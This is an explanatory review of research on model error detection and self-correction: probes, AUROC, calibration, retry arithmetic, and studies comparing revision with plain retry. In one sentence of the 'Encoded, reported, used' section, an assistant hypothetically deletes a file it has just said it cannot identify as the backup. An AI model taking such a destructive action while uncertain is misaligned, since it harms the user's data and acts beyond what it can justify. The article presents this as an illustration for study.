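# Can Language Models Tell Which of Their Own Errors They Can Correct?

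## Errors, confidence and hidden states: the background

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, make errors when they answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks. A model can correct some of these errors by trying again. It can correct others only with information or help that it lacks, and some remain whatever anyone does with that model. Researchers have begun to ask whether anything inside a model distinguishes these kinds of error, and whether the model behaves differently for each kind.

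Suppose a user asks an assistant two things: how many days after 3 March is 20 April, and in what year did the people of a small parish finish their chapel? The assistant answers 47 and 1874, and puts its confidence at 90% both times. Both answers are wrong. The user asks for a second look. On the first question the assistant counts through March and April and gets 48. On the second it repeats 1874, or switches to 1868, because the date never appeared in the text it learned from and no amount of reconsidering will put it there. Somebody has to open the parish register. A warning that both answers might be wrong would have helped the user a little, but it would not have shown which one to send back and which one to look up. (An error is only ever correctable by some particular method, and here the register would have fixed what a second look could not.)

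The errors a model can correct could differ from its other errors in the probabilities it computes as it writes, in the internal vectors that produce those probabilities, or in the confidence it states when asked.

### Tokens, sampling and log-probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After the words "So long and thanks for", the logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, so a wrong pick becomes part of the text on which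 every later pick depends.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same answer every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so "all" comes up in about 44 runs out of 100 and "that" in about 8. The temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax, controls how evenly the probability is spread. A temperature of 0.5 raises "all" to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. A temperature of 10 leaves the four tokens almost equally likely. A retry, meaning a fresh attempt at the same problem, repeats the error under greedy decoding but may avoid it under sampling. The share of correct answers among many samples shows how often chance alone would fix the error.

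The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If the model writes "all" with probability 0.44 and then "the" with probability 0.77, the pair has a probability of 0.34 and a log-probability of −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08. This total falls as an answer gets longer, so researchers commonly divide it by the number of tokens, which gives −0.54 here. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses a length-normalised figure of this kind as the model's confidence in its answer.

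The probability a model assigns to an answer is a rough measure of its confidence, because it applies to a particular string of tokens rather than to the claim the string expresses. A model may split its probability among "48", "48 days" and "forty-eight", so that each looks doubtful even though all three mean the same thing.

### Hidden states and probes

Behind the probabilities lie the hidden states. A model consists of a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token in the text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

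$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other tokens. The MLP term comes from a small neural network that transforms each token's vector separately. Its input, $h'_\ell$, is the vector after the attention term has been added. Each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, so information from an early layer can remain in the final vector. The model computes the next token's logits from that final vector.

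A hidden state may contain information that is lost when the model converts it into a next-token prediction. This possibility motivates *What do your logits know?* (2026), and it is the reason to examine hidden states even though output probabilities are much easier to get.

No one can read a list of thousands of numbers by eye, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the vector as input and predicts some property. For a yes-or-no property the simplest version is

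$$\hat{y} = g(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in the vector, $b$ is a constant and $g$ squeezes the result into a probability. To build a probe for correctness, researchers put a large set of questions with known answers to the model and grade what comes back. They save the hidden state at one layer and one token, often the last token of the answer, and label it right or wrong. They fit $w$ and $b$ on part of the collection and test the probe on the rest.

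A probe must be tested on held-out cases, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training cases. The difficulty of the test depends on what the researchers hold out. A probe that has only learned that the model tends to get chemistry questions wrong will do well on new questions from the same exam but may fail on an exam in another subject.

Barez and colleagues recommend further checks. One is a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on inputs with random labels. The probe's accuracy on this task comes from its own capacity to fit patterns, and its selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that reaches 85% on real labels and 80% on random ones provides very little evidence. Simple probes also provide better evidence than powerful ones. If the vector contains the question and the answer, a large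 enough probe could in principle solve the problem itself and check the answer, and its success would then reflect the probe's computation rather than the model's.

*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, records several interpretations that researchers have given to a good probe score, from the quality of the representation to the ease of extracting information from it. A good score that has passed these checks can safely be taken to show only that the information is present in the vector, in a form that this kind of classifier can extract. It does not show that the model uses the information. The information may also be present when a probe fails, since a different probe, or one applied to another layer, might have found it.

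### AUROC

Probes, log-probabilities and stated confidences all give each answer a number. Researchers mostly compare these numbers using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

| Answer | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | right |
| B | 0.8 | wrong |
| C | 0.7 | right |
| D | 0.6 | right |
| E | 0.3 | wrong |

Pairing every right answer with every wrong one gives six pairs. A scores higher than both B and E, while C and D score higher than E but not B. The right answer therefore scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A tie would count as half a pair. Random scores would give an AUROC of around 0.5, and scores that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would give 1.

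The name comes from another way to calculate the same number, which *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes for human confidence ratings. This method uses each score in turn as a cut-off and plots the share of right answers at or above it against the share of wrong answers at or above it. The area under the resulting curve is again 0.67 for the five answers in the table.

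AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, as *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Dividing every score in the table by ten would not change it.

An AUROC also depends on which two groups it compares. A score that gives 0.9 to every right answer and 0.1 to every wrong one detects errors perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But it can't separate the wrong answers that a second look would fix from those it wouldn't. All the wrong answers, including the miscounted days and the misdated chapel, have the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. A high AUROC for detecting errors is therefore no evidence that a score can tell the fixable ones from the rest.

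### Calibration and sensitivity

AUROC does not depend on the level of the scores, so it cannot measure calibration. Confidence is calibrated if answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level, and AUROC is one measure of it.

A forecaster can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse, as two invented weather forecasters show. In their town it rains on 40 days out of 100. Anna forecasts a 40% chance of rain every day. She is perfectly calibrated, but her AUROC is 0.5 because her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones, so they don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Ben forecasts 60% before each rainy day and 50% before each dry day. He is badly calibrated, because it always rains after he gives 60%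 and never after he gives 50%. Yet his AUROC is 1, and a listener who compared his forecasts with the weather for a few weeks could then tell from each forecast whether it would rain.

A single overall score can hide this. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, with rain counting as 1 and no rain as 0, and lower is better. Anna gets 0.24 and Ben 0.214, which looks like a near tie. Fleming and Lau give the decomposition that exposes the difference:

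$$\text{Brier} = \text{outcome variance} + \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution}$$

The outcome variance is 0.24 for both forecasters because they forecast the same weather. Resolution measures how much the frequency of rain differs between days with different forecasts. Anna has no calibration error and no resolution, while Ben has a calibration error of 0.214 and a resolution of 0.24, the maximum for this town's weather. A judge who is consistently wrong can also have high resolution. In the cell-classification task of *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), someone who got every cell wrong with complete confidence would have the maximum resolution, and a colleague who knew to reverse the verdicts would get every cell right.

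Research on evaluating AI includes examples similar to Anna and Ben. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives one like Anna, in which each of 100 cardinals is assigned a 1% chance of becoming pope. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't show which cardinals are more likely to be chosen. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) describe a respondent like Ben, who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. The two numbers separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but a user who reads "99%" as near certainty will trust the wrong answers too.

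Sensitivity, which is needed to sort errors, is harder to improve than calibration. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), developers can often fix calibration after training by rescaling, which means fitting a curve from the raw confidence to the observed frequency of right answers, while improving sensitivity typically requires changes to the model's architecture or training. Rescaling would make Ben's confidence scores perfect, but it can't help Anna because she gives every answer the same confidence.

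Sensitivity is also hard to compare fairly, because it tends to rise and fall with performance on the task itself. Someone who guesses every answer on a two-choice test, for example, cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones, because the right ones are right only by chance. Servajean and Servajean stress that a gap in AUROC between two models may therefore reflect only a gap in accuracy. They favour a correction from psychology called meta-d′, which estimates how well an ideal observer would have to perform the task to produce the observed confidence ratings. This estimate is divided by the respondent's actual performance. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the available information, and a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of it is lost. The method assumes a choice between two options, so it does not transfer directly to free-form answers.

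### Encoded, reported, used

People often say that a model "can tell" when it is wrong. This can mean three things, any of which can be true without the others. The model's hidden states may encode information about whether an answer is wrong, which a probe can read. The model's text may report that information. Or the model may use it, so that it changes what the model does. In the case of the chapel, a probe might estimate from the hidden state at "1874" that the date is unlikely to be correct; the assistant might write that it is unsure of the date; or it might decline to guess and suggest the parish register.

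A model can encode information without reporting it because, as *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) emphasises, the standard interface passes on only the final text. A statement of confidence is part of that text, and the model generates it token by token, as it was trained to. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a statement may reflect a learned style of communication more than the state of the model. For example, an assistant that habitually hedges will write "I may be mistaken" even after a correct answer.

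A model that reports uncertainty may not act on it. For example, an assistant can write that it is unsure which of two files is the backup and then delete one of them. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), makes a similar distinction between monitoring, which covers judgments of uncertainty or progress, and control, which covers choosing a strategy or redirecting effort. Servajean and Servajean also test separately whether a model's confidence tracks its accuracy and whether its decisions shift when the consequences of one kind of mistake get worse.

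A model does not necessarily use the information encoded in its hidden states, though readers of probing studies can easily assume that it does. A probe may extract information that the model's later layers cannot use, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, or information left over from earlier processing. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that doubt in the hidden states has no effect until the model writes it out, on the grounds that each new token depends on the text so far. That seems too strong. Through attention, the computation at each new token draws on vectors from earlier tokens, so unwritten doubt could affect later behaviour. Experiments are needed to establish whether it does.

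One such experiment is amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe. Researchers take the direction $w$ that a probe has found, subtract from the hidden state whatever lies along it, and let the model carry on with the altered vector:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

If the model's behaviour changes after the subtraction, that is evidence that the model was using the information, provided the subtraction did not damage something else. A lack of change is inconclusive, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

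## What makes an error correctable

A probe for correctability needs labelled training cases, and these are harder to get than labels for correctness. A grader can mark an answer wrong by comparing it with the known one. To find out whether an error is correctable, someone has to try to correct it, and the result depends on how they try. Let $x$ be one failure (a question together with the model's wrong answer), $r$ a method of repair and $k$ its budget, counted in attempts, tokens or money. The correctability of the failure is then

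$$C(x; r, k) = P(\text{the answer delivered is right} \mid x, r, k)$$

An error is correctable by that method within that budget if this probability is high. For the misdated chapel, the probability is close to 0 with a second look and close to 1 with a search of the parish register.

### Methods of repair

In a retry, the model answers the question again, with nothing added to the prompt. In revision, the model sees its earlier answer and writes a new one; researchers call this self-correction when there is no outside feedback. In longer reasoning, the model writes more steps before answering. A hint gives the model part of the solution, such as a reminder that March has 31 days. Outside feedback comes from something that has checked the answer, such as a test that a program fails. Other repairs supply a fact the model lacks or bring in a stronger helper, such as a person or a more capable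 model.

How correctable a failure looks depends on the repair method. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) collected 252 failed programs that a small coding model had written to make a simulated robot arm lift or stack cubes. Each repair method had five tries per failure, all starting from the original scene. Writing a new program with no guidance solved 68.3% of the failures. Adding short instructions matched to the type of failure, such as grasping the object before lifting it, raised this to 85.3%. When the model had to edit its failed program with the same kind of instructions, it solved only 21.4%. The request was also worded differently in the editing condition, so the old code may not fully explain the drop.

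*PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that whether a coding agent could recover from its errors depended on how strong its helper was. A coding agent is a model that reads files and runs commands to fix software. The researchers restored 223 of the agent's failed runs to a point just before it first changed the source code, then let it continue with one of several kinds of help.

| Help given to the agent | Failed runs recovered |
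|---|---|
| None | 4.0% |
| A prompt to reconsider its reasoning | 5.8% |
| A plan from the agent's own model | 5.4% |
| A plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.9% |
| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.4% |

A plan made little difference unless a better model had written it. But the agent ran at temperature 0, which leaves little room for chance, so a sampled retry might have recovered more than 4.0%.

Whether a model can correct an error using outside feedback depends a great deal on how precisely the feedback locates the fault. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models the error messages from their failed programs. The models repaired about 77% of name errors, where the message identifies the undefined variable, but only about 45% of failures where the program ran but produced the wrong output.

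### The arithmetic of retrying

If each try at a problem succeeds with probability $s$, independently of the others, then $n$ tries all fail with probability $(1-s)^n$. The chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-s)^n$$

With a 30% chance per try, three tries give 1 − 0.7³ = 66%. With a 2% chance they give 6%, and it would take 53 tries to reach 66%. (The formula applies to sampling, not to greedy decoding.)

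Each problem has its own $s$, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) explains, and putting the average $s$ into the formula gives too high a figure. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove this for any spread of difficulty in *When More Sampling Hurts*. Suppose a model solves half the questions in a set 60% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average is 30%, for which the formula gives 66% after three tries. But the model will solve 94% of the first half in three tries and none of the second, or 47% overall.

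A model's success rate is lower when it retries only the questions it got wrong, because a wrong answer is evidence that the question is hard for the model. If a model can't answer 50 of 100 questions and has a 60% chance of answering each of the others correctly, its first attempt leaves about 70 errors, 50 of them on the impossible questions. A retry fixes about 12 of the other 20, so the model recovers 17% of its errors, compared with its first-attempt accuracy of 30%.

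Researchers have to estimate $s$ by sampling, and a small sample can't distinguish a low $s$ from zero. If a model has a 2% chance of answering correctly on each try, 16 samples will contain no right answer 72% of the time. An error that looks uncorrectable after 16 tries may just need more tries.

A system that makes several tries also has to recognise which answer is right. A test suite can do this for software, and a proof checker can do it for formal proofs. Without such a check, a system might take a vote among its answers. Suppose 30% of tries at the question about 3 March give the correct 48 days and 50% give 47. A vote among a hundred tries will almost always return 47, and further tries only make that outcome more certain. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that extra tries make a right answer more likely to appear but give no new information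 about which answer is right.

Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, tested a small model on 441 hard geometry problems. It answered 24.2% correctly on a single try. With 16 tries, at least one was right for 68.9% of the problems, but a vote weighted by a trained checker's scores picked the right answer for only 38.0%. Only someone with the answer key could reach 68.9% by choosing among the tries, which is why the definition of correctability refers to the answer delivered.

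### Knowledge that is stored but not recalled

A model may answer a factual question wrongly even though it has stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tests for storage by giving a model the Wikipedia passage that leads up to a fact and checking whether it can supply the fact. By this test, frontier models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts. Without reasoning first, they could not recall 25–33% of the facts when asked about them in several ways. Across the 13 models tested, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly.

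Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, asked how small a hint would be enough to correct a model's error. They began the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model complete it by greedy decoding. The questions came from three English datasets of trivia and search queries. The main results cover only answers of two or more tokens, so the hint never gave away the whole answer. The hint corrected 46% of the errors of Llama 3.1 8B and 47% of those of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

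They then compared the cue with longer reasoning. They counted an error as recoverable by thinking if at least one of 16 sampled reasoning attempts reached the right answer.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 4,628 | 3,058 |
| Recoverable by thinking | 59.3% | 47.2% |
| Corrected by the cue, among those recoverable by thinking | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Corrected by the cue, among the rest | 26.6% | 33.8% |

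The two repairs largely succeed on the same errors, as expected if both bring out stored knowledge. But some of the corrections in the bottom row may be guesses, because the first token reveals part of the answer. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without having known it.

Sok and colleagues tested how far guessing could explain the result by giving four models a correct and an incorrect first token for the same question. The two tokens were matched for type of answer and for how probable the model had found them. If a token only narrowed the options, the models should have been equally confident after either one. They were more confident after the correct token in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. This preference is modest, but it is evidence of some stored knowledge.

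The cue can correct many errors, but it is a diagnostic tool rather than a practical fix because whoever supplies it must already know the answer. When Llama 3.1 8B searched over possible first characters by itself, accuracy rose only a little, because the model usually assigned higher confidence to its own wrong start than to the right one.

### Repairs that start again

Repair suggests keeping the good part of an answer and replacing the bad part. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) examined how often the reasoning of one model, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, had a good part to keep. The model is weak by current standards and solved about 28% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt.

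In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, earning $18 a day. The model multiplied 16 by 3 to get 48, subtracted 3 and then 4, and doubled the result to get $82. Its arithmetic is correct, but nothing in the problem justifies multiplying 16 by 3.

Of 1,068 failures, only 32.9% contained a false equation that a computer algebra system could locate, and in about half of those it was the first equation. Hegde concludes that at most about 16% of the failures contain a correct beginning for a repair to preserve. That limit seems too low because it counts only correct work that comes before a false equation. A model may start sensibly and then choose the wrong operation while calculating correctly throughout. For example, a solution that began with 16 − 3 = 13 and then added the four eggs used for baking, instead of subtracting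 them, would have a useful first step that Hegde's count excludes.

The repair results support the broader argument better. For one kind of retry, Hegde diagnosed the type of failure and used the diagnosis to choose worked examples for the prompt. This recovered 18.5% of the 1,068 failures, compared with 15.1% for a retry without the diagnosis. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), but it amounts to about 36 problems, and retrying without the diagnosis achieved most of the same gain.

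Hegde also developed a better way to spot wrong answers. The method turns the model's written working into a short program, changes one number in the question, and compares the program's output with the model's answer to the changed question. In the duck problem, raising the price to $5 makes the program give $205, but the model answered $450, so the working fails the test. Working that passed was right 60.6% of the time, compared with 31.6% for all the working tested. But using these results to choose between first and second attempts raised accuracy only from 27.8% to 29.0%, which could be due to chance.

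The reason is that a retry can also spoil a right answer. Let $R$ be the share of wrong answers that a retry repairs, $D$ the share of right answers that it damages, and $\pi$ the share of flagged answers that are really wrong. Replacing every flagged answer helps only if

$$\pi > \frac{D}{R + D}$$

In Hegde's main test, a simpler detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 (87.6%) were wrong. Retrying corrected 58 of the wrong answers (12.3%) but replaced 50 of the 67 right ones (74.6%) with wrong answers, for a net gain of eight correct answers out of 1,319 questions. At those rates, retrying helps only if more than 85.9% of the flagged answers are wrong. Even a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have gained only about 66 correct answers. These proportions come from one old model, and a model whose errors are mostly local slips could gain far more from good detection.

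### Lucky answers and missing facts

A retry can also reach the right answer by bad reasoning. On a multiple-choice question with four options, three random guesses include the right one 58% of the time. Numerical answers to geometry problems are harder to guess, but Yue and Qu found that right answers to these problems also often rested on invalid reasoning. For each of 195 problems with at least one right answer among the samples, they selected one solution with the right answer and had GPT-5.4 check the reasoning without being told whether the answer was correct. It judged 12 solutions supported and 181 invalid, and was uncertain about two. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked. The solutions came from a small model working on unusually hard problems, so the proportion may be very different for other models or problems.

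The definition of correctability counts all 195 as right. That suits a user who only needs the number, but in most of these cases a student who needs a proof still has a failed answer. Researchers have to decide whether a correct number is enough before they label errors as correctable. Otherwise, a probe trained on the labels may partly learn to predict which answers will be right by luck.

When the model lacks a fact that the answer depends on, a retry can correct the error almost only by luck. Suppose the assistant knows only that the chapel dates from some year in a fifty-year period and guesses evenly among them. Each try has a 2% chance of being right, so 53 tries would include the right year about two times in three, but the assistant couldn't tell which year it was. The correctability of the answer it delivers therefore stays at about 2%. Longer reasoning helps only if the date follows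 from something else the model knows. A more capable model without access to the register may do no better.

Calderon and colleagues report high storage rates for facts from Wikipedia, but this problem remains for facts that exist only in a local archive or in the user's head. For example, if someone asks when to leave for the station without saying which train they are catching, the model needs to ask them.

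### Plain retry as the baseline

A model given another attempt may succeed simply because it tried again, whatever correction method it used. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, therefore used plain retry as a control. Three coding models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, had up to eight further attempts at each programming task they failed. They either started afresh or saw their failed program, with or without the test results.

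The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks at the first attempt. Revising its programs with test results raised this to 68.8%, but plain retry, in which the model did not see its old program, raised it to 74.9%. Seeing the old program made the model less likely to succeed, apparently because it kept reproducing that program with small changes. Plain retry also beat revision with test results for the 3-billion-parameter model, and the two were statistically tied at 7 billion.

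Feedback can help stronger models more than independent sampling does. In Arimbur's tests, an 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with error messages than with five independent samples (76.8% against 79.9%). Two larger models did better with the messages, by 2.4 and 3.6 points, and a third did equally well with both methods. These gains were small, and the two methods used different temperatures, so the messages may not account for all of the difference.

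Beating plain retry still does not show that a repair worked by diagnosing the error. In Aphale and Singh's robot experiment, instructions matched to the failure beat plain retry by 17 points, but instructions written for a different type of failure did just as well (86.1% against 85.3%). What helped was apparently general advice about the task, which the model could have been given from the start. On another task, fitting a nut, the advice was to grasp the object in the wrong place, and recovery was 82.5%, compared with 97.5% for plain retry.

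Anyone who claims that a model can correct some share of its errors has to state the repair method, the budget, and the share that plain retry corrects on the same failures.

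## Noticing an error, locating it and repairing it

A model can succeed on a plain retry without judging its first answer. Self-correction seems to also require the model to recognise that the answer is wrong (detection), find the step where it went wrong (localisation) and replace the answer with a correct one (repair).

Even in a simple case, a model can notice, locate or repair an error without doing all three. Suppose the assistant got 47 days because it counted 27 days left in March after the 3rd, instead of 28, and then added 20. On a second look, it might recognize that 47 is wrong but place the error in the 20. It might find the mistake in the March count but make a new one while fixing it. Or it might count again and write 48 without having judged its first answer. An experiment that records only the accuracy before and after the second look can't distinguish these cases.

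### What a second look gains and loses

Let $A$ be the share of questions a model gets right at first, and $b$ the share of those right answers that it spoils on a second look. Let $d$ be the share of its wrong answers that it changes, and $c$ the share of those changes that give the right answer. Its accuracy after revision is

$$A(1-b) + (1-A)\,d\,c$$

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. It changes 40% of its 20 wrong answers, and 30% of those changes are right, so it fixes 2.4 errors on average. If it also changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, it loses four and its accuracy falls to 78.4%. If it changes only 1% of them, its accuracy rises to 81.6%. The break-even point is 3%. For a model that starts at 95% and fixes the same share of its errors, the break-even point is about 0.6%, because it has more right answers to lose and fewer errors to fix.

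*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) also separates keeping right answers from fixing wrong ones, and reports a trade-off between the two when researchers change the prompt.

In the experiments that first cast serious doubt on self-correction, models lost more correct answers than they gained. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had several models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5%, and to 89.0% after a second round. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point on GSM8K, but its accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, fell from 75.8% to 41.8% after two rounds.

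Huang and colleagues found that some of the gains reported in earlier studies came from using the answer key to stop the revision as soon as the answer was right. This sets $b$ to zero, so accuracy cannot fall. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. But CommonSenseQA questions have five options, and a model that crossed out each rejected option and guessed at random among the rest would fix half its errors in two rounds, reaching about 88%.

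Other gains came from a poor first prompt. An earlier study had reported that scores rose from 44.0 to 67.0 after self-correction on a task of writing text that uses a list of required words. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

A survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks through prompting alone. The exceptions were tasks unusually suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers break into parts the model can check separately. Correction also worked with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale training. The survey identified the bottleneck as generating feedback, meaning that models could not identify what was wrong with their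 answers.

### Telling a model that it is wrong

If detection were the only obstacle, a model that is told its answer is wrong should be able to fix it. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* with 709 questions that asked the model which of four lines of reasoning best explained a given answer to a mathematics problem. They told the model whether its choice was right, but never which option was right. A model that dropped the rejected option and guessed among the other three would correct 33.3% of its errors on average.

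| Model | Accuracy at first | Errors corrected once told |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 33.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% | 16.8% |
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 17.1% |

Only DeepSeek-R1 and Claude did better than guessing. Llama and Mistral did about half as well as guessing, so they must often have repeated the rejected answer or favored another wrong one. For these models, detecting the error was not the only obstacle.

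The models also had some ability to detect errors without being told. They changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, yet their accuracy hardly moved. Tao and colleagues take this to mean that the models flag errors but don't reliably fix them. The formula suggests that weak detection also contributed. On a multiple-choice question, any change to a right answer makes it wrong. A model that starts at 80% accuracy and corrects a third of the wrong answers it changes will improve only if it changes wrong answers more than 12 times as often as right ones. A ratio of three would lower its accuracy.

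Tao and colleagues also compared revision with answering again from scratch. On these questions, no model did significantly better when it could see its first answer, and Claude did about two points worse. Human crowdworkers given the same instructions improved from 83% to 88% on average. Newer models were no better at improving their answers. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% on its second pass, and GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1%. The prompt may have contributed to these results, because it asked the model to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. On another task, rating film reviews, a more neutral prompt led to far fewer changes and a smaller drop in performance.

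### The hypothesis of deeper errors

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured detection and repair separately on 500 of the more complex problems in GSM8K. Each model first judged whether its wrong solutions were correct. In a separate test, Li asked it to check the same solutions and fix any errors.

| | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at first | 66.4% | 70.4% | 94.0% |
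| Number of errors | 168 | 148 | 30 |
| Errors judged wrong | 81.5% | 10.1% | 56.7% |
| Errors corrected | 26.8% | 29.1% | 16.7% |

Detection did not predict correction. Haiku corrected nearly three times as many errors as it had flagged, presumably because it solved some problems again and got a different answer. The detection rates are hard to interpret because they were measured only on wrong answers. A model that labeled every solution wrong would score 100%, so GPT-3.5's 81.5% may partly reflect a tendency to label solutions wrong even when they are correct.

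DeepSeek-Chat was the most accurate model but corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which come from misreading the problem or choosing the wrong approach, while weaker models often make arithmetic mistakes that a second look can fix. The models' own labels fit this explanation, as GPT-3.5 labeled 62% of its errors as calculation errors, compared with 22% for DeepSeek-Chat.

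The evidence for the hypothesis is thin. DeepSeek-Chat corrected 5 of 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval of 6% to 35% includes the rates of both other models. No human checked the labels. Haiku classed only 37% of its errors as calculation errors, yet it corrected the largest share. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, the most accurate models also corrected the most errors once told about them.

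A safer, weaker version of the hypothesis is that, as with plain retries, the questions a strong model still gets wrong tend to be hard for it, whether its errors were slips or misunderstandings.

### Answers that are easy to check

The early negative results do not hold for every task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several kinds of problem and found an overall gain on each. The largest gains were on SAT problems, where the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Finding such a choice can be very hard, but checking one is easy. The other tests below are BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles, and Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert-level questions. The percentages for DeepSeek V3.1 follow from the published counts of answers that changed:

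| Task | Accuracy before | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 78.6% | 0.5% | 68% | 92.7% |
| BBEH, open-ended | 35.3% | 7% | 22% | 47.0% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 39.0% | 8% | 11% | 42.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 13.5% | 63% | 17% | 20.0% |

The SAT result shows good self-correction, because the model kept almost all its right answers and fixed most of the wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, it changed nearly two-thirds of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose because it had started with more than six wrong answers for every right one. A model that is usually wrong has few right answers to lose by changing its answers, so such a gain is poor evidence that it can detect its errors.

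Within BBEH, self-correction also tended to help more on puzzles whose answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65), although other language models rated how easy they were to check. Self-correction can make answers worse when there is no clear standard of correctness. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

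The same data give mixed support to the hypothesis of deeper errors. On the open-ended puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model on BBEH, corrected 9% of its errors, while DeepSeek corrected 22%. On the multiple-choice puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro corrected 25% and DeepSeek 11%. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with independent samples or a vote, so some of the gains may come simply from the extra reasoning.

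### Errors shown as someone else's

A model may leave an error alone even though it could fix the same error in someone else's work. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same wrong statement, such as "The answer is 3" after the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?", either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The model then continued. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

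$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, but only 20% after its own, would have a blind spot of 75%. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. These models were able to correct many of their own errors but did not do so.

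A model may leave an error in its own answer uncorrected simply because it has finished answering, although the term "blind spot" implies that it failed to detect the error. It tends to stop once its answer is complete, whereas a false statement from a user prompts it to reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error forces the model to continue, and this reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

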